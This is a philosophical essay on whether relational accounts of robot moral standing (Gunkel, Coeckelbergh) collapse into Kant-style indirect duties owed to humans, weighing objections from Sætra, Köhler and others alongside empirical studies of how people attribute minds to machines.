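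Rolston (1994), in *Value in Nature and the Nature of Value*, states the position that such value is "anthropogenic even though it is not anthropocentric", a formula that fits the robot debate well. Tourists in Yosemite admire the giant sequoias for their age and size, not as timber. When they call a tree valuable, they report taking an interest in it, which doesn't have to mean that it satisfies a desire. They generate the value, but it isn't centred on their well-being.

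Rolston describes this view to reject it. If visitors bring the value with them, he argues, nothing has been added to the tree, and the value would more accurately be called "extrinsic". As Benzoni summarises the difference, other creatures on Callicott's theory are valuable for themselves but not in themselves. Rolston also denies that human beings are the only valuers. A free-tailed bat can find her way out of a dark cave, catch hundreds of insects an hour and get back to her own pup, and he thinks it absurd to say that she values neither the insects nor the pup.

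Both objections concern the source of the value, and neither shows that the tourists admire the sequoias for the tourists' sake. So even a philosopher who thinks that value with a human source is second-rate has no reason to accept step 3, the claim that whatever owes its standing to human responses counts only for human beings. Step 3 is false as a general claim, and it is the premise for which the critics need further support.

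The case of the dog in the will also limits what relationalists can conclude here. The dog benefits from being fed, but the executor may well owe the feeding to the aunt, who trusted him with it. His duty regarding the dog would then be indirect, even though it serves the dog's good. So showing that people can value a robot for its own sake doesn't show that the nephew owes the robot anything.

### A narrower premise about robots

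A critic can retreat to the narrower claim that human responses to *robots* serve only human good. The most natural support for this claim is that robots have no good of their own. The pupfish and the dog do, since the pupfish can die out and the dog can starve. Rolston extends the idea to plants. He thinks they benefit from sun and nutrients although they feel nothing, because a tree, unlike a rock, grows, repairs its wounds and resists death. A company programmed the aunt's robot to return to its charger when the battery runs low so that she wouldn't have to plug it in. It is natural to say that this routine is good for her, even though it looks a little like a plant turning to the light. A relationalist could contest this by looking for some good of the robot's own, but he has agreed not to base any of his argument on what the robot is like inside.

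That gap is serious, but it doesn't quite establish the critic's conclusion. Rolston's travellers also value the coloured rock of the Grand Canyon for itself, and rock has no good of its own. A duty to leave the rock alone might benefit nobody. So a robot with no good of its own could be like the shovel, which matters only for its use, or like the canyon, which people value as an end (philosophers call such value "final"). We can't tell which just from knowing that the robot can't benefit.

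Who benefits from a practice also doesn't settle whether a duty is owed to the robot or to people. Barrow discusses soldiers who became so attached to their military robot, Boomer, that they gave it two medals and a funeral. He points out that other robots of the same model would not have received this, so the soldiers were responding to their history with Boomer and not to its design. The funeral presumably benefited the soldiers, since it is hard to see how it benefited Boomer. But a funeral for a dead comrade also comforts the mourners, and nobody concludes from this that they were honouring him for their own sake.

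The critics have a better argument if they focus on the ground of value instead of its source. Callicott remarks that people don't value things arbitrarily but give one another reasons. In his example, a gardener is about to smash a cracked pitcher to improve her soil, and a friend points out that it would still hold dried flowers. That is a reason to value the pitcher as a means. People also give reasons to value something as an end, as abolitionists did on behalf of slaves and Tom Regan did on behalf of animals.

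If the aunt tells her nephew that the robot keeps her company, she gives him a reason to value it as a means. If she says she sees it as someone, she states a fact about herself, which gives him a reason to consider *her*. She can also describe the years she and the robot have spent together, but as far as anyone knows, only she experienced them. On Callicott's theory, humans are the source of the fish's value, but the reasons for valuing it can still be about the fish, as Pister's could be. On a relational account of robots, humans are the source of the robot's value and also supply much of the ground for it.

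Even if human perception decides whether a robot has moral standing, that doesn't make humans the beneficiaries of the resulting duties. When a couple adopts a girl, their duties arise entirely from what adults did: the couple applied and signed, and a court approved. Yet they owe those duties to the girl, and the duties serve her good. The comparison gives relationalists only limited help, because the girl mattered before the adoption, which settled only who has to look after her. Relationalists need facts about what humans do or perceive to settle both who owes the robot something and whether anyone can owe it anything at all.

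### Human standpoints, interruptions and weak anthropocentrism

Relationalists might answer the charge by saying that every ethics is somebody's, and that this somebody has always been human. Sætra mentions philosophers who think anthropocentrism is unavoidable for this reason. Rolston, who opposes the idea that value is human-made, accepts the starting point but rejects the conclusion. He writes elsewhere that all human knowing involves "looking out from where we are". According to the abstract of *Nature, the genesis of value, and human understanding*, every knower takes part in what he knows, but this does not make the discovery of value in nature anthropocentric. Knudsen (2021), in *Fænomenologi og antropocentrisme*, distinguishes anthropocentrism about what exists, about knowledge and about ethics, and argues that none of these entails the others.

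The point about standpoints is a fair answer to Barrow, because every moral theory involves a human judge, but it is a poor answer to Sætra. A doctor reads a thermometer with human eyes, but her reading doesn't give the patient a fever. Likewise, a dog is sentient or not whatever an observer thinks. Relationalists make the stronger claim that the human response helps to create moral standing. The point about standpoints justifies relying on human perception, but it doesn't explain how a human response could help to create standing.

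A follower of Levinas would dispute step 1 instead. If the chirp stops the nephew's arm before he has decided anything, the demand comes from the robot, and his perception only registers it. This would also explain how Gunkel and Coeckelbergh can describe our response both as something the other obliges us to give and as something we decide. We would be deciding how to answer a demand that we didn't choose to receive.

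Yet an experience can be involuntary and still be mostly a fact about the person who has it. A man doesn't choose his horror of spiders, and it shows very little about the spider. A smoke alarm interrupts people more insistently than any companion robot, but nobody feels he has wronged it by taking out the battery. The Levinasian has to say whether the robot makes its demand even on a nephew who feels nothing. If it does, human perception doesn't decide everything, but something else must explain why the robot makes a demand and the hammer doesn't, and the obvious candidates are the robot's own features. If it doesn't, the demand exists only where a human feels it, and step 1 stands.

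Relationalists could also accept the label. Sætra himself suggests that they might do better to call their view "weak anthropocentrism", a term he takes from the environmental philosopher Eugene Hargrove, and to argue that it is preferable to the strong kind. Barrow likewise says that the concession need not hurt them. Willert and Knudsen, in *Anthropocentrism in the Anthropocene*, treat only some forms of anthropocentrism as implausible and morally objectionable. One common definition would not apply to relationalists at all. Rolston, in *Converging versus Reconstituting Environmental Ethics*, quotes an account of anthropocentrism as the view that everything nonhuman on earth exists or is available for human benefit, which is not the view of someone who gives a robot standing for its own sake.

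This is the relationalists' best reply on the question of indirect duties. Whether their position reduces to the indirect-duty view depends on for whose sake the robot counts and to whom people owe the duty. Relationalists can admit that human beings do the valuing without changing their answer to either question. But Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could then no longer claim avoiding anthropocentric bias as a strength of their approach without saying which kind they mean, and Gunkel would need a different reason for his complaint against Darling. Barrow thinks that a further problem would remain even then. If each person's relationship with a robot determines what that person owes it, a relationalist has no grounds for objecting when a stranger who has no relationship with the family robot kicks it.

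Gunkel and Coeckelbergh have not said which of these replies they would choose. In a section of their 2025 chapter, they discuss what they call two of the most common criticisms, relativism and the return of properties. They present Sætra there only as the author of his second objection. To explain it, they borrow a phrase from his first, that standing depends on "how something is treated, and not what it is". They don't mention what he concluded from that first objection, that on relational accounts human beings are key to determining value.

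Gunkel and Coeckelbergh come closest to answering this argument when they respond to the charge of relativism. They repeat Coeckelbergh's point that an established moral status is a social fact, which the nephew can't cancel by disagreeing. But the community that establishes the status consists of human beings, so this response replaces one human perspective with many. They also don't say for whose sake the community grants the robot its status.

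## Whether the robot's properties return through the relation

The aunt didn't grow fond of her robot for no reason. It greets her in the morning and chirps when she strokes it. If the company had sold her a grey box that printed reminders about her tablets, she would probably have put it in a drawer. Sætra builds his second objection on facts of this kind. How people relate to a thing depends on its properties, he argues, so relationalism is itself a properties approach in camouflage. (Abootaleb Safdari, as Gunkel and Coeckelbergh report, similarly warns that Coeckelbergh risks slipping back into the approach he set out to avoid.)

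The objection leads to a dilemma. People have relations with their kettles and cars, and presumably not all of these relations give standing, so something has to explain which ones do. If the explanation is a real property of the robot, such as being pleased to see the aunt, then the robot has standing because of that property, and the relation is just how people come to notice it. If the robot only has to *seem* pleased, then the account describes the psychology of people who live with robots, and the nephew can accept all of it while denying that he owes the robot anything.

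A relational account that required a robot to really have certain properties would give any robot that had them the direct standing Kant denied the dog. But nobody knows that the aunt's robot has them, so the account couldn't show that the nephew owes it anything. If the robot only has to seem to have them, the relevant facts are about the aunt, and the duty is most naturally owed to her. Either way, a critic can expect to find only indirect duties regarding the robots that people now keep at home.

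### Why a relation starts and why it counts

Sætra writes that properties determine how we relate to other things. That is a claim about what causes a relation, but the cause needn't be what makes the relation matter. A man may marry a woman because he loves her singing. If she loses her voice, he still owes her what he promised, because his duty comes from the promise. A relationalist can treat the chirp the same way. The chirp drew the aunt to the robot, but if the speaker broke and she kept talking to the robot every morning, the relationalist could say that the robot's standing hadn't changed.

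This answers the objection as Sætra words it, but it doesn't remove the dilemma. The aunt has owned her kettle longer than her robot and uses it more often. A relationalist who counts her years with the robot but not those with the kettle will probably say the robot responds to her. He then has to say whether it responds in the sense that matters or only appears to.

Sætra describes the same choice. If a relationship requires an actual capacity to reciprocate, he thinks even the most sophisticated lifelike robots don't qualify. If perceived capacities are enough, he expects absurd results. He adds that someone who judges beings only by his relations to them will often give standing to the same beings as before, because he relates in the required way to those with human properties.

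### One seal or every seal

Sætra uses Paro, the robotic seal, to ask how far such duties extend. Suppose someone spends time with one Paro and feels a rapport with it. If only actual relations create duties, that person has responsibilities towards that seal and none towards any other. If the *potential* for a relation is enough, and people can bond with Paros, then every Paro deserves consideration, including those still in their boxes. Sætra thinks this leads straight back to the properties approach.

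He is right, although the property is unusual. Whether people can bond with a Paro robot seal depends on the people as well as on the seal, much as whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on who eats it. A relationalist could rely on this property without asking whether the seal is conscious. But suppose the seal is still in its box and people would find it lovable. That gives a shop a reason to stock it, but it is hard to see how it gives the seal a claim on anyone.

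Duties to the particular seal that somebody knows fit a relational account better. *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity* (Liu and Wang, 2026) seems to point this way, since a seal still in its box has no relation to continue. Suppose a care home has to throw out one of two identical seals, and the residents have lived with one of them for a year. Most people would keep that one, but the residents' attachment explains this as well as any duty to the seal does.

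To separate the two explanations, suppose that a carer throws away the old seal overnight and replaces it with an identical one. Nobody notices, and the residents are as happy as before. The carer may have wronged the residents by deceiving them, but an account based on continuity would have to show that she also wronged the seal.

### The volleyball and the blanket

Sætra's third objection is that people see human qualities in almost anything. His examples are a child's security blanket and the volleyball that a stranded man treats as a friend in the film *Cast Away*. If a person's own experience of the relationship determines moral standing, the blanket and the volleyball may have it. If somebody else decides which relationships count, relationalists have to say who decides and by what criteria.

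One reply to the charge of relativism is that an established moral status is a social fact. This might exclude the volleyball, since the stranded man has no community to share his view of it, but it doesn't exclude the blanket. The child's parents call the blanket by its name, wash it on a gentle cycle and drive back forty miles when they have left it at a hotel, and her brother has learned not to grab it. Nobody concludes that the parents owe it to the blanket to drive back. They owe it to the child, and the duty ends if she says she is too old for the blanket.

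The family never declared a duty to the blanket, as a defender of the performative view could point out, but most people who are careful with a companion robot haven't declared a duty to it either. Their behaviour alone doesn't tell us whether they treat the robot as a son or as a blanket.

### Köhler on puppets and minds

A relationalist could restrict which responses count, for instance to those of people who know what they are dealing with. Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, argues that any plausible restriction brings back the questions about minds that relationalists hoped to avoid. He is arguing against what he calls minimalism, the hope of finding sufficient conditions for granting moral status without taking sides in the philosophy of mind.

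Köhler interprets relational accounts by analogy with a theory of colour on which a thing is red because it looks red to certain observers in certain conditions. On this reading, a robot would have moral status because certain observers, in certain conditions, respond to it with moral regard, such as affection for it or discomfort when someone mistreats it. Köhler admits that this may not be Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's official view, but the reading makes their account definite enough to test.

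Köhler's test uses Robovie, a humanoid robot. In an experiment he describes, children aged nine to fifteen spent about fifteen minutes with Robovie, chatting and playing a game, and it asked them for a hug. Then an adult ordered it into a closet, and Robovie protested that the closet was dark and lonely. Köhler expects anyone in the child's place to feel distress. But a person in another room was operating the robot. Köhler thinks that once we learn this, the distress may linger, but we stop judging that Robovie is worthy of moral consideration.

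Köhler adds two imaginary cases from the philosophy of mind. A "Blockhead twin" looks and acts exactly like a certain person, but only because a chip inside it lists every input the person could meet and the matching output. Köhler thinks that if a boulder were about to crush both and you could save only one, you should obviously save the person. In the "Global Brain", every adult on earth plays the part of one neuron by phoning others according to a list of instructions, and the network steers a robot body that behaves like a human being. Some philosophers think the Global Brain would have a mind. Köhler points out that if they persuaded us, we would also change our view of its moral status, and shutting it down to save a human would become a real dilemma.

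In all these cases, people's judgments about whether something has moral status follow their judgments about whether it has a mind. Köhler explains that much of moral regard consists in feeling for another being and putting ourselves in its place, which draws on our ability to work out what others think and feel. That ability misfires when we attribute thoughts and feelings to a puppet. So relationalists should count only the responses people have when it isn't misfiring, but nobody can say when it is misfiring without assumptions about which things have minds.

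Köhler reports no data on how people's judgements change when they learn about the puppet. The elderly people who fuss over Paro usually know that it is a robot, so knowing this doesn't always stop people from treating a thing gently. But a person can be gentle with the robot seal without believing that dropping it would wrong it, and Köhler's claim is about that belief.

Köhler denies that the argument assumes from the start that only things with minds can count morally. He allows that people might have a distinct kind of moral regard for a magnificent oak, one that doesn't depend on seeing a mind in it. But social robots don't evoke that kind of regard; people feel for Robovie, for example, because it seems lonely.

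A relationalist might also object that Köhler ignores the language, history and social norms that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel emphasise. Köhler answers that these influence people's actual responses, but that actual responses can't settle moral status. If they did, slaves would have no moral status relative to owners who had hardened themselves to the slaves' suffering. Moral status has to depend instead on how people would respond after honest engagement, undistorted by misconceptions. This standard rules out the slave owner's indifference, but it also seems to rule out the child's belief that Robovie is lonely.

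Relationalists could reject the intuitions about puppets as products of bias. Köhler sees no good reason to, partly because those intuitions leave room for duties concerning mindless things. He notes that a thing that doesn't matter in itself can still matter because people care about it. He values his wedding ring, for example, far more than identical rings. If people's caring about a mindless robot gives us a duty concerning it, that duty is indirect. Köhler doesn't show that relationalists can offer only indirect duties, since he says only that their view needs assumptions about minds to be plausible. But if the aunt's robot has no mind, his argument gives the nephew a reason to think it matters the way the ring does, because someone cares about it.

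A machine could have a mind and evoke no moral regard, the reverse of Köhler's puppets, which evoke it without having a mind. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026) lists five objections to the social-relational approach: its dependence on human recognition, neglect of intrinsic properties, anthropocentric bias, potential for exploitation, and exclusion of nonsocial AI. To illustrate the last, suppose that a self-aware program managed stock in a warehouse and no human ever dealt with it. If standing depended on actual relations with people, the program would have no standing. The chapter would instead base moral status on qualities such as rationality, autonomy and self-awareness, in any species or machine. That list is demanding, and an infant would do badly on it. But the objection doesn't depend on the list, because it would be just as strong if the program could suffer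 but had none of those qualities.

### Properties that come afterwards

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that their critics have misunderstood their aim, which is to change the function of properties rather than do without them. They quote Joshua Gellers, author of *Rights for Robots*, who points out that Coeckelbergh left room for properties as they appear to us in a social setting. Sætra also cites Gellers, but for the concession that a relational approach has to borrow something from the properties approach. Against Sætra, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh repeat their claim that people respond first and find the properties afterwards. They call such properties "retroactively (presup)posited", a phrase borrowed from Slavoj Žižek, and conclude that the properties approach is a relational approach in disguise.

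In a passage from *Humans and Robots* (2020) that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, Sven Nyholm says Gunkel is probably right that people don't usually begin with neutral facts about others and then work out how to treat them. But Nyholm doesn't think this shows that properties, especially mental ones, are unimportant in determining which treatment is morally appropriate.

Nyholm is right to separate these questions. The toy dog in the burning shed showed that a response isn't right just because it came first, but a later check can still confirm it, provided the check could have gone against it. Suppose a doctor is sure at first glance that her patient has pneumonia, and then orders an X-ray. If the X-ray shows pneumonia, it justifies the treatment even though she was already convinced, as long as she would have counted clear lungs as evidence against her diagnosis.

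Some checks on animals and robots meet this condition. A vet can see whether a limping dog walks better on painkillers, and the result doesn't depend on how fond anyone is of the dog. An engineer can open the robot and find that it plays the chirp whenever a sensor under the fur registers pressure. That finding explains the chirp and might surprise the aunt, but it doesn't prove that the robot feels nothing.

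Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could make their point more strongly by arguing that people often invent properties to defend what they have already decided, and that such a defence is worthless. Slave owners, for example, decided that slaves didn't count and then "found" that they lacked reason. But the way to show that this was false was to point to what the slaves could think and do. Showing that a property is just an excuse usually involves looking at the being in question.

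People can correct appearances even if, as Gunkel and Coeckelbergh argue from Kant, we know things only as they appear to us. A stick half under water looks bent, but anyone can run a hand along it and find that it is straight, without going beyond experience. Likewise, the child can go into the next room and meet the puppet's operator. The Kantian argument also threatens the relational account, because Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that social relationships, unlike inner properties, are "objectively observable". If people can observe relationships well enough to base moral status on them, it is unclear why they can never learn enough about a robot.

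Gunkel and Coeckelbergh claim only that their reversal is "just as likely" as the usual order, and perhaps more honest. If every properties approach really is relationalism in disguise, then so is the view that robots don't count because they can't feel. Someone who holds that view has also responded first and found his reasons afterwards, so the reply gives the nephew no reason to prefer his aunt's response to his own. In *Is it time for robot rights?*, Müller (2021) calls proposals to reject the distinction between "is" and "ought" or to make a relational turn "ultimately unmotivated".

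### Experiments on which comes first

Whether people respond to a machine before they attribute properties to it is partly an empirical question. If they do, dealing with a machine should lead them to credit it with more of a mind. Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021) tested something close to this in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, using a program that generates pictures in the style of paintings. They analysed answers from 140 people recruited online. One group rated the program's mind and then priced ten of its pictures at between $0 and $10,000. The other group priced the pictures first.

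Seeing the pictures first made no significant difference to how much mind people attributed to the program. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated its capacity for experiences such as happiness at 0.42 if they had already seen the pictures and 0.25 if they hadn't, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They rated its ability to create and to experience art slightly higher after seeing the pictures, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for how highly each person valued the pictures.

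The order mattered more for the prices. People who had first answered questions about the program's mind valued its pictures at $2,149 on average, compared with $3,244 in the other group. Thinking about the program's mind, or its lack of one, seems to have changed how they responded to its work. This fits the views of Sætra and Nyholm better than those of Gunkel and Coeckelbergh. But pricing a picture is very different from showing moral regard, and Lima and colleagues concede that looking at pictures may be too weak an interaction to count as a social relation.

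A second study with 263 people varied how highly *other people* seemed to value the pictures. Some participants saw the typical prices from the first study, while others saw prices three times higher or three times lower. They also rated the program on statements such as "has legitimate interests" and "deserves moral consideration". Inflated prices led people to raise their own valuations of the pictures, but the program's average rating was 1.17 out of 4 and didn't differ significantly between the groups. If anything, people who saw the inflated prices credited the program with less agency than people who rated it before seeing any pictures.

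Banks (2021) studied richer responses in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, but did not test their order. She showed 442 people in the United States a video of one of three robots: a humanoid, a spider-like robot with six legs, or a stationary machine with one eye. All three were called Ray and gave the same speech in the same voice. She then asked them for stories about how people might treat Ray well or badly.

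In the stories about good treatment, people often brought Ray into human society by befriending it or affirming that it was a person, while in those about bad treatment they often reduced it to a thing. Banks infers that whether people see a robot as something that can be wronged depends largely on how they treat the boundary between humans and machines. This sounds relational, but she also notes that to imagine a robot being affected by what people do to it, one has to ascribe inner states to it. The stories therefore include both how people treated Ray and the inner states they ascribed to it, and they can't show which came first. Banks's instructions asked people to imagine moral and immoral treatment of a robot, so the stories also don't show how many would have thought of Ray in this way unprompted.

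Other evidence points in both directions. In her review of earlier research, Banks cites a finding that people are more verbally aggressive towards a robot when they see less of a mind in it, and another suggesting that watching a robot suffer may lead people to infer a mind. The claim in the title of *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* fits the order that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh describe. To separate the influence of the relationship from that of perceived mind, researchers could have some people live with a robot for weeks while others met it once, and tell half of each group that a hidden person was operating it. The results would show whether the relationship still affects how people respond to the robot when they see no mind in it, though not whether that response is justified.

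### Responses that somebody designed

Companies can also design machines to draw the response from people. *Dangerous liaisons* is mainly about the moral status of human beings, which some philosophers base on the practices through which people come to respect one another. It argues that social AI creates a problem for that view as well as for views based on traits. Developers give machines traits that people treat as morally relevant in one another, and also make them copy how people and animals interact, so neither the traits nor the interaction can be taken at face value.

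For someone who treats the chirp as a sign of feeling, the difficulty is one of evidence. When a dog yelps, it is more likely to be hurt than when it doesn't. But suppose that the company would have installed the same chirp whether or not the robot could feel anything. Then

P(chirp | the robot feels) = P(chirp | the robot doesn't feel),

and by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, hearing the chirp should leave the aunt exactly as confident as she was before.

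A relationalist can answer that on his account the response to the chirp helps to create the robot's standing, so he never offered the chirp as evidence. This makes the designers' influence more troubling, because a company could place new duties on the nephew by tuning a sound. It could also profit from those duties if owners came to feel that they owed an ageing robot another year of paid repairs.

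That leaves the further normative grounds that *Dangerous liaisons* calls for. If those grounds include whether the robot feels anything when it chirps, the account depends on the robot's properties again. Relationalists could instead look for them in the relation, asking whether the company was honest and whether the aunt would feel the same if she knew how the chirp worked. That test doesn't require anyone to settle whether the robot has a mind. But if the company printed the mechanism on the box, the aunt could read it and stay just as fond of the robot. Her attachment would then pass the test, but so would a child's attachment to a blanket she knows is only a blanket.

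## Coeckelbergh's defence of indirect standing for robots

In a paper that appeared online in 2020, Coeckelbergh imagines a toy much like the child's blanket, an interactive robot bear called "Teddy Bear 2.0". He asks whether people should treat it as Kant thought a master should treat his old dog. A child with an ordinary teddy bear knows that she is pretending it is alive. The robot bear's software helps to create the illusion, so it can fool her more easily.

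He starts by admitting a weakness in his own approach. He thinks that relational accounts explain fairly well how someone comes to treat a bear or a robot as a companion. But the fact that she cares about it doesn't seem to justify giving it moral standing, and it remains unclear whether anyone owes robots anything. He therefore sets direct standing aside and argues that a robot should get *indirect* standing if it meets at least one of four conditions:

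1. Other people would regard someone who did something bad to the robot as a bad person, or as a danger to human beings.
2. A human user is attached to the robot and feels empathy for it.
3. The robot takes part in some joint activity with a human, and it is desirable or necessary for that activity to continue.
4. A user seriously doubts whether the robot has moral standing.

Each condition is sufficient but not necessary, so other arguments, including direct ones, could succeed. The aunt's robot might well meet all four conditions, but each would give her nephew a quite different reason to put down the hammer.

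### What the neighbours would think

The first condition adapts Kant's argument about the dog. Coeckelbergh adds that what is virtuous depends on how other people see it as well as on the agent's own view. So the nephew's duty rests on what smashing the robot would do to his character, as he and others judge it. The duty benefits him and the people he will deal with later. Smashing the robot in secret would still breach the duty, because the condition concerns what people *would* think.

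The duty would lapse if he moved to a town where people smash old robots at parties and think no worse of anyone for it. Kant's duty would remain, since cruelty could dull a man's sympathy even if all his neighbours approved. Coeckelbergh's version of the duty is less secure than Kant's because it depends on other people's opinions.

The neighbours' reason for disapproving also matters. If they think the nephew wronged the robot, they already credit it with the standing that their disapproval was supposed to give it. If they think he was heartless towards his aunt, the second condition covers the case.

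### Attachment and joint activity

To illustrate the second condition, Coeckelbergh describes a care robot that comforts a patient. A visitor shouldn't hit it, out of respect for the patient's feelings. The nephew's duty likewise rests on his aunt's attachment to the robot and her moral standing, and she is the one who benefits. The duty ends if she loses interest in the robot or gives him permission. Coeckelbergh calls her relationship with the robot "one-directional", so he doesn't claim that the robot cares about her.

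Coeckelbergh assumes that direct standing is always higher than indirect standing, and that how much indirect standing a robot has depends on how fully it meets the conditions. But duties based on direct standing aren't always stronger than duties based on indirect standing. The nephew's reason not to devastate his aunt may well be stronger than his reason to avoid slightly annoying a dog.

The third condition appeals to consequences. Coeckelbergh compares the robot to a dog that a child plays with and to a dog that a blind person relies on. The aunt's robot helps her take her tablets on time, so smashing it would be bad for her. The duty not to smash it lapses when she no longer needs the help, or if the nephew can promptly install an equally good replacement. The condition also requires the joint activity to be good, so it doesn't protect a robot that serves as a burglar's lookout.

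Coeckelbergh acknowledges that people can give similar arguments for protecting any object, for example that somebody owns it. He thinks his conditions are especially relevant to robots that seem alive, because these are more likely to evoke attachment and doubt. An old teddy bear might have some indirect standing, and the robotic Teddy Bear 2.0 might have more. But if a child has slept with the old bear for six years and got the robot last week, the old bear has the stronger claim under the second condition.

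Coeckelbergh also extends these duties beyond the people who are attached to a robot. He borrows the idea of moral imagination from Steven Fesmire, who developed it from the ethics of the pragmatist John Dewey. We can ask whether we can imagine having a relationship with a robot, rather than whether anyone has one, which could extend moral concern to the entire planet and beyond. This would protect the aunt's robot after her death, since her nephew can easily imagine another lonely person becoming fond of it. But the nephew can also imagine becoming fond of a volleyball. If imagined attachment is enough, the condition excludes very little, and it is hard to see whose feelings the nephew would be respecting.

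The first three conditions largely repeat arguments that Coeckelbergh found inadequate in 2010. He objected then that appeals to the value people give to things have an "entirely non-relational" justification. Ten years later he treats the aunt's attachment as a relation and bases an argument on it, even though her attachment is still a fact about her.

### Doubt about the robot itself

The fourth condition is precautionary. Coeckelbergh imagines a dog owner in Kant's time who shares the common belief that dogs are mere things but sometimes doubts it after living with one. The owner should give the dog the benefit of the doubt, because people have made terrible mistakes about who has moral standing. Similarly, someone who can't tell whether an agent online is a human being or a program shouldn't press a button that might destroy it.

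Although Coeckelbergh gives no formula, a simple one shows how such reasoning works. Let *p* be the probability that the robot has standing of its own, *W* how bad it would be to smash it if it does, and *c* the cost of sparing it. Precaution favours sparing the robot when

*p* × *W* > *c*.

Here *W* measures a wrong to the robot. The aunt's feelings and the nephew's character don't appear anywhere. If *p* is zero, this reason for sparing the robot disappears, however fond of it the aunt is.

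Coeckelbergh nevertheless calls the argument indirect, because it is rooted in a human being's doubt. But a doubt isn't *about* a person just because that person has it. A hunter who sees a bush move and holds his fire because there might be a child behind it is acting on his own doubt, but for the child's sake. When Coeckelbergh applies his four conditions to an octopus, the doubt he describes is about whether it can feel pain and pleasure, which is one of the octopus's own properties.

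Suppose the only open question about the robot was whether it feels anything, and an engineer proves that it doesn't. The aunt still doubts him. There is no longer any risk of wronging the robot, so the precautionary reason is gone even though her doubt remains. Her doubt was therefore not the ground of the duty. The nephew may still want to avoid upsetting her, but the second condition already covers that.

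So this duty benefits the robot, if it benefits anyone, and it ends when good evidence removes the doubt. A defender of Coeckelbergh could reply that the nephew owes it to himself not to act recklessly, or to society not to cut short what people might learn about robots. (Coeckelbergh does mention the loss of opportunities for moral learning.) However, smashing the robot is reckless only because the robot might be the kind of thing that people can wrong. The fourth argument is therefore better understood as an argument for caution about a possible *direct* duty.

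In their later chapter, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh count a similar argument, Sebo's appeal to a high probability of sentience, as an example of the properties approach. Sebo's argument differs from Coeckelbergh's in one respect, since a person can doubt something without good reason, while a probability is supposed to reflect the evidence. But Coeckelbergh also lets other people question a user's doubts, and he thinks widespread agreement justifies a more robust standing. People have to look at the robot to judge whether a doubt is reasonable.

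Coeckelbergh lists "serious" doubt as a condition, but when he explains it he says that *any* doubt is enough for at least some standing. This matters because almost anyone can feel slight doubt when a machine begs not to be switched off, and manufacturers could easily design machines to provoke it.

Coeckelbergh also says that what the robot really is doesn't seem to matter for indirect standing. This is true of the second condition, since the aunt is attached to the robot whether or not its chirp expresses anything. But it can't be true of the fourth, because if nothing about the robot could make the doubter right or wrong, there would be no mistake to guard against.

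### Three meanings of "indirect"

In the 2020 paper, Coeckelbergh seems to concede the critics' charge. He says that in all four arguments the robot's standing derives entirely from valuing humans' relation to it and their experience of it. He doesn't see how anyone could give robots direct standing, and he puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks they have it. He also says that his and Gunkel's earlier use of Levinas to give animals moral standing can be read as implying an indirect approach.

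How much Coeckelbergh concedes depends on what "indirect" means. In 2010 he presented the relational approach as a third option, neither direct nor indirect. In 2020 he defined direct arguments as those that rely on a thing's intrinsic properties. A relational account doesn't rely on those properties, so it can't be direct, and if every argument is either direct or indirect, it is indirect by definition. He also gave a narrower definition, on which an indirect argument rests on the moral standing of whoever gives the thing its standing. Both definitions differ from Svoboda's, on which an indirect duty regarding something derives from a duty to someone else.

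The three definitions can classify the same duty differently:

| Duty | Does it rest on something other than X's own properties? | Does it rest on the standing of the people who value X? | Does it derive from a duty to someone other than X? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A walker doesn't kick a stray dog (X), because it would hurt the dog | No | No | No |
| A mother has special duties to her son (X), because he is hers | Yes | No | No |
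| The nephew leaves a watch (X) alone, because his aunt treasures it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The nephew spares the robot (X), in case it can feel | No, it rests on properties the robot may have | No | No |

The critics claim that relationalists who talk about duties to robots are really describing duties to people. To show this, they need the definition in the last column. Pointing out that the duties rest on relations isn't enough, because the mother's duties to her son rest on relations too.

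Coeckelbergh therefore concedes less than he seems to in his remark about Levinas. He calls that approach indirect because it builds on the ethical relationship instead of on the animal's intrinsic properties. It is indirect only in the sense that a mother's special duties are. But he does make a substantive concession when he says that the robot's standing derives entirely from valuing a human relation. In the second and third arguments, the nephew should respect that relation because the people in it count, so his duty is to them.

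### Other-directed and other-based

Coeckelbergh replies to the worry that indirect arguments leave the robot out. Drawing on Levinas, he says the relational approach can be "other-directed" without being "other-based". In a concrete situation, a person's moral concern is for the other, even though the approach doesn't rest on the other's intrinsic properties. For example, the nephew might lower his hammer with his attention entirely on the robot and no thought of his aunt.

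This describes well how many people feel, but what someone is concerned about doesn't determine to whom he owes a duty. A man who comforts a crying child usually thinks about the child and not about his own virtue, and an account of moral life that ignored this would be odd. But the parents who drive back forty miles for their daughter's blanket may worry about the blanket the whole way, and any duty they have to fetch it is still owed to her.

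Kant could also accept "other-directed but not other-based" as a description of his own view of animals, since on that view a master directs his gratitude at his old dog but doesn't owe it to the dog. So the distinction doesn't separate Coeckelbergh's account from Kant's.

Coeckelbergh could strengthen the phrase by adding that concern for the robot must be for the robot's sake. But then he would have to explain how the robot can have a sake, or why it matters as an end, when the concern is based entirely on human experience.

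Coeckelbergh isn't sure that Levinas belongs on the indirect side. He suspects that Levinas ultimately relies on something absolute in the other person, in which case Levinas's ethics would be "extremely direct". On this reading, our obligations come from the other's otherness, and the relationship matters less. Coeckelbergh rightly says that his four arguments don't need this part of Levinas, but it is the part that would help someone who wants to say that the robot itself makes a demand on the nephew.

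### Where human standing comes from

In the first three arguments, the robot's standing depends on people who already have standing. If the aunt didn't count morally, her attachment to the robot would give her nephew no reason to spare it. Coeckelbergh notices that he has been assuming that humans have direct standing, apparently because of their intrinsic properties, since he treats them as beings who feel, play, think and doubt.

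This looks like a double standard to a relationalist. Coeckelbergh asks why we question the standing of nonhumans but never our own. If standing arises in relations, human standing should too. But if the robot counts because the aunt does, and the aunt counts because her neighbours relate to her in the right way, then the neighbours' standing must also come from somewhere.

The chain may end with people who have moral standing because of their own properties, since standing can derive from someone else's only if someone has it independently. A relationalist who accepts this uses the properties approach for human beings and indirect duties for robots, which is roughly Kant's position.

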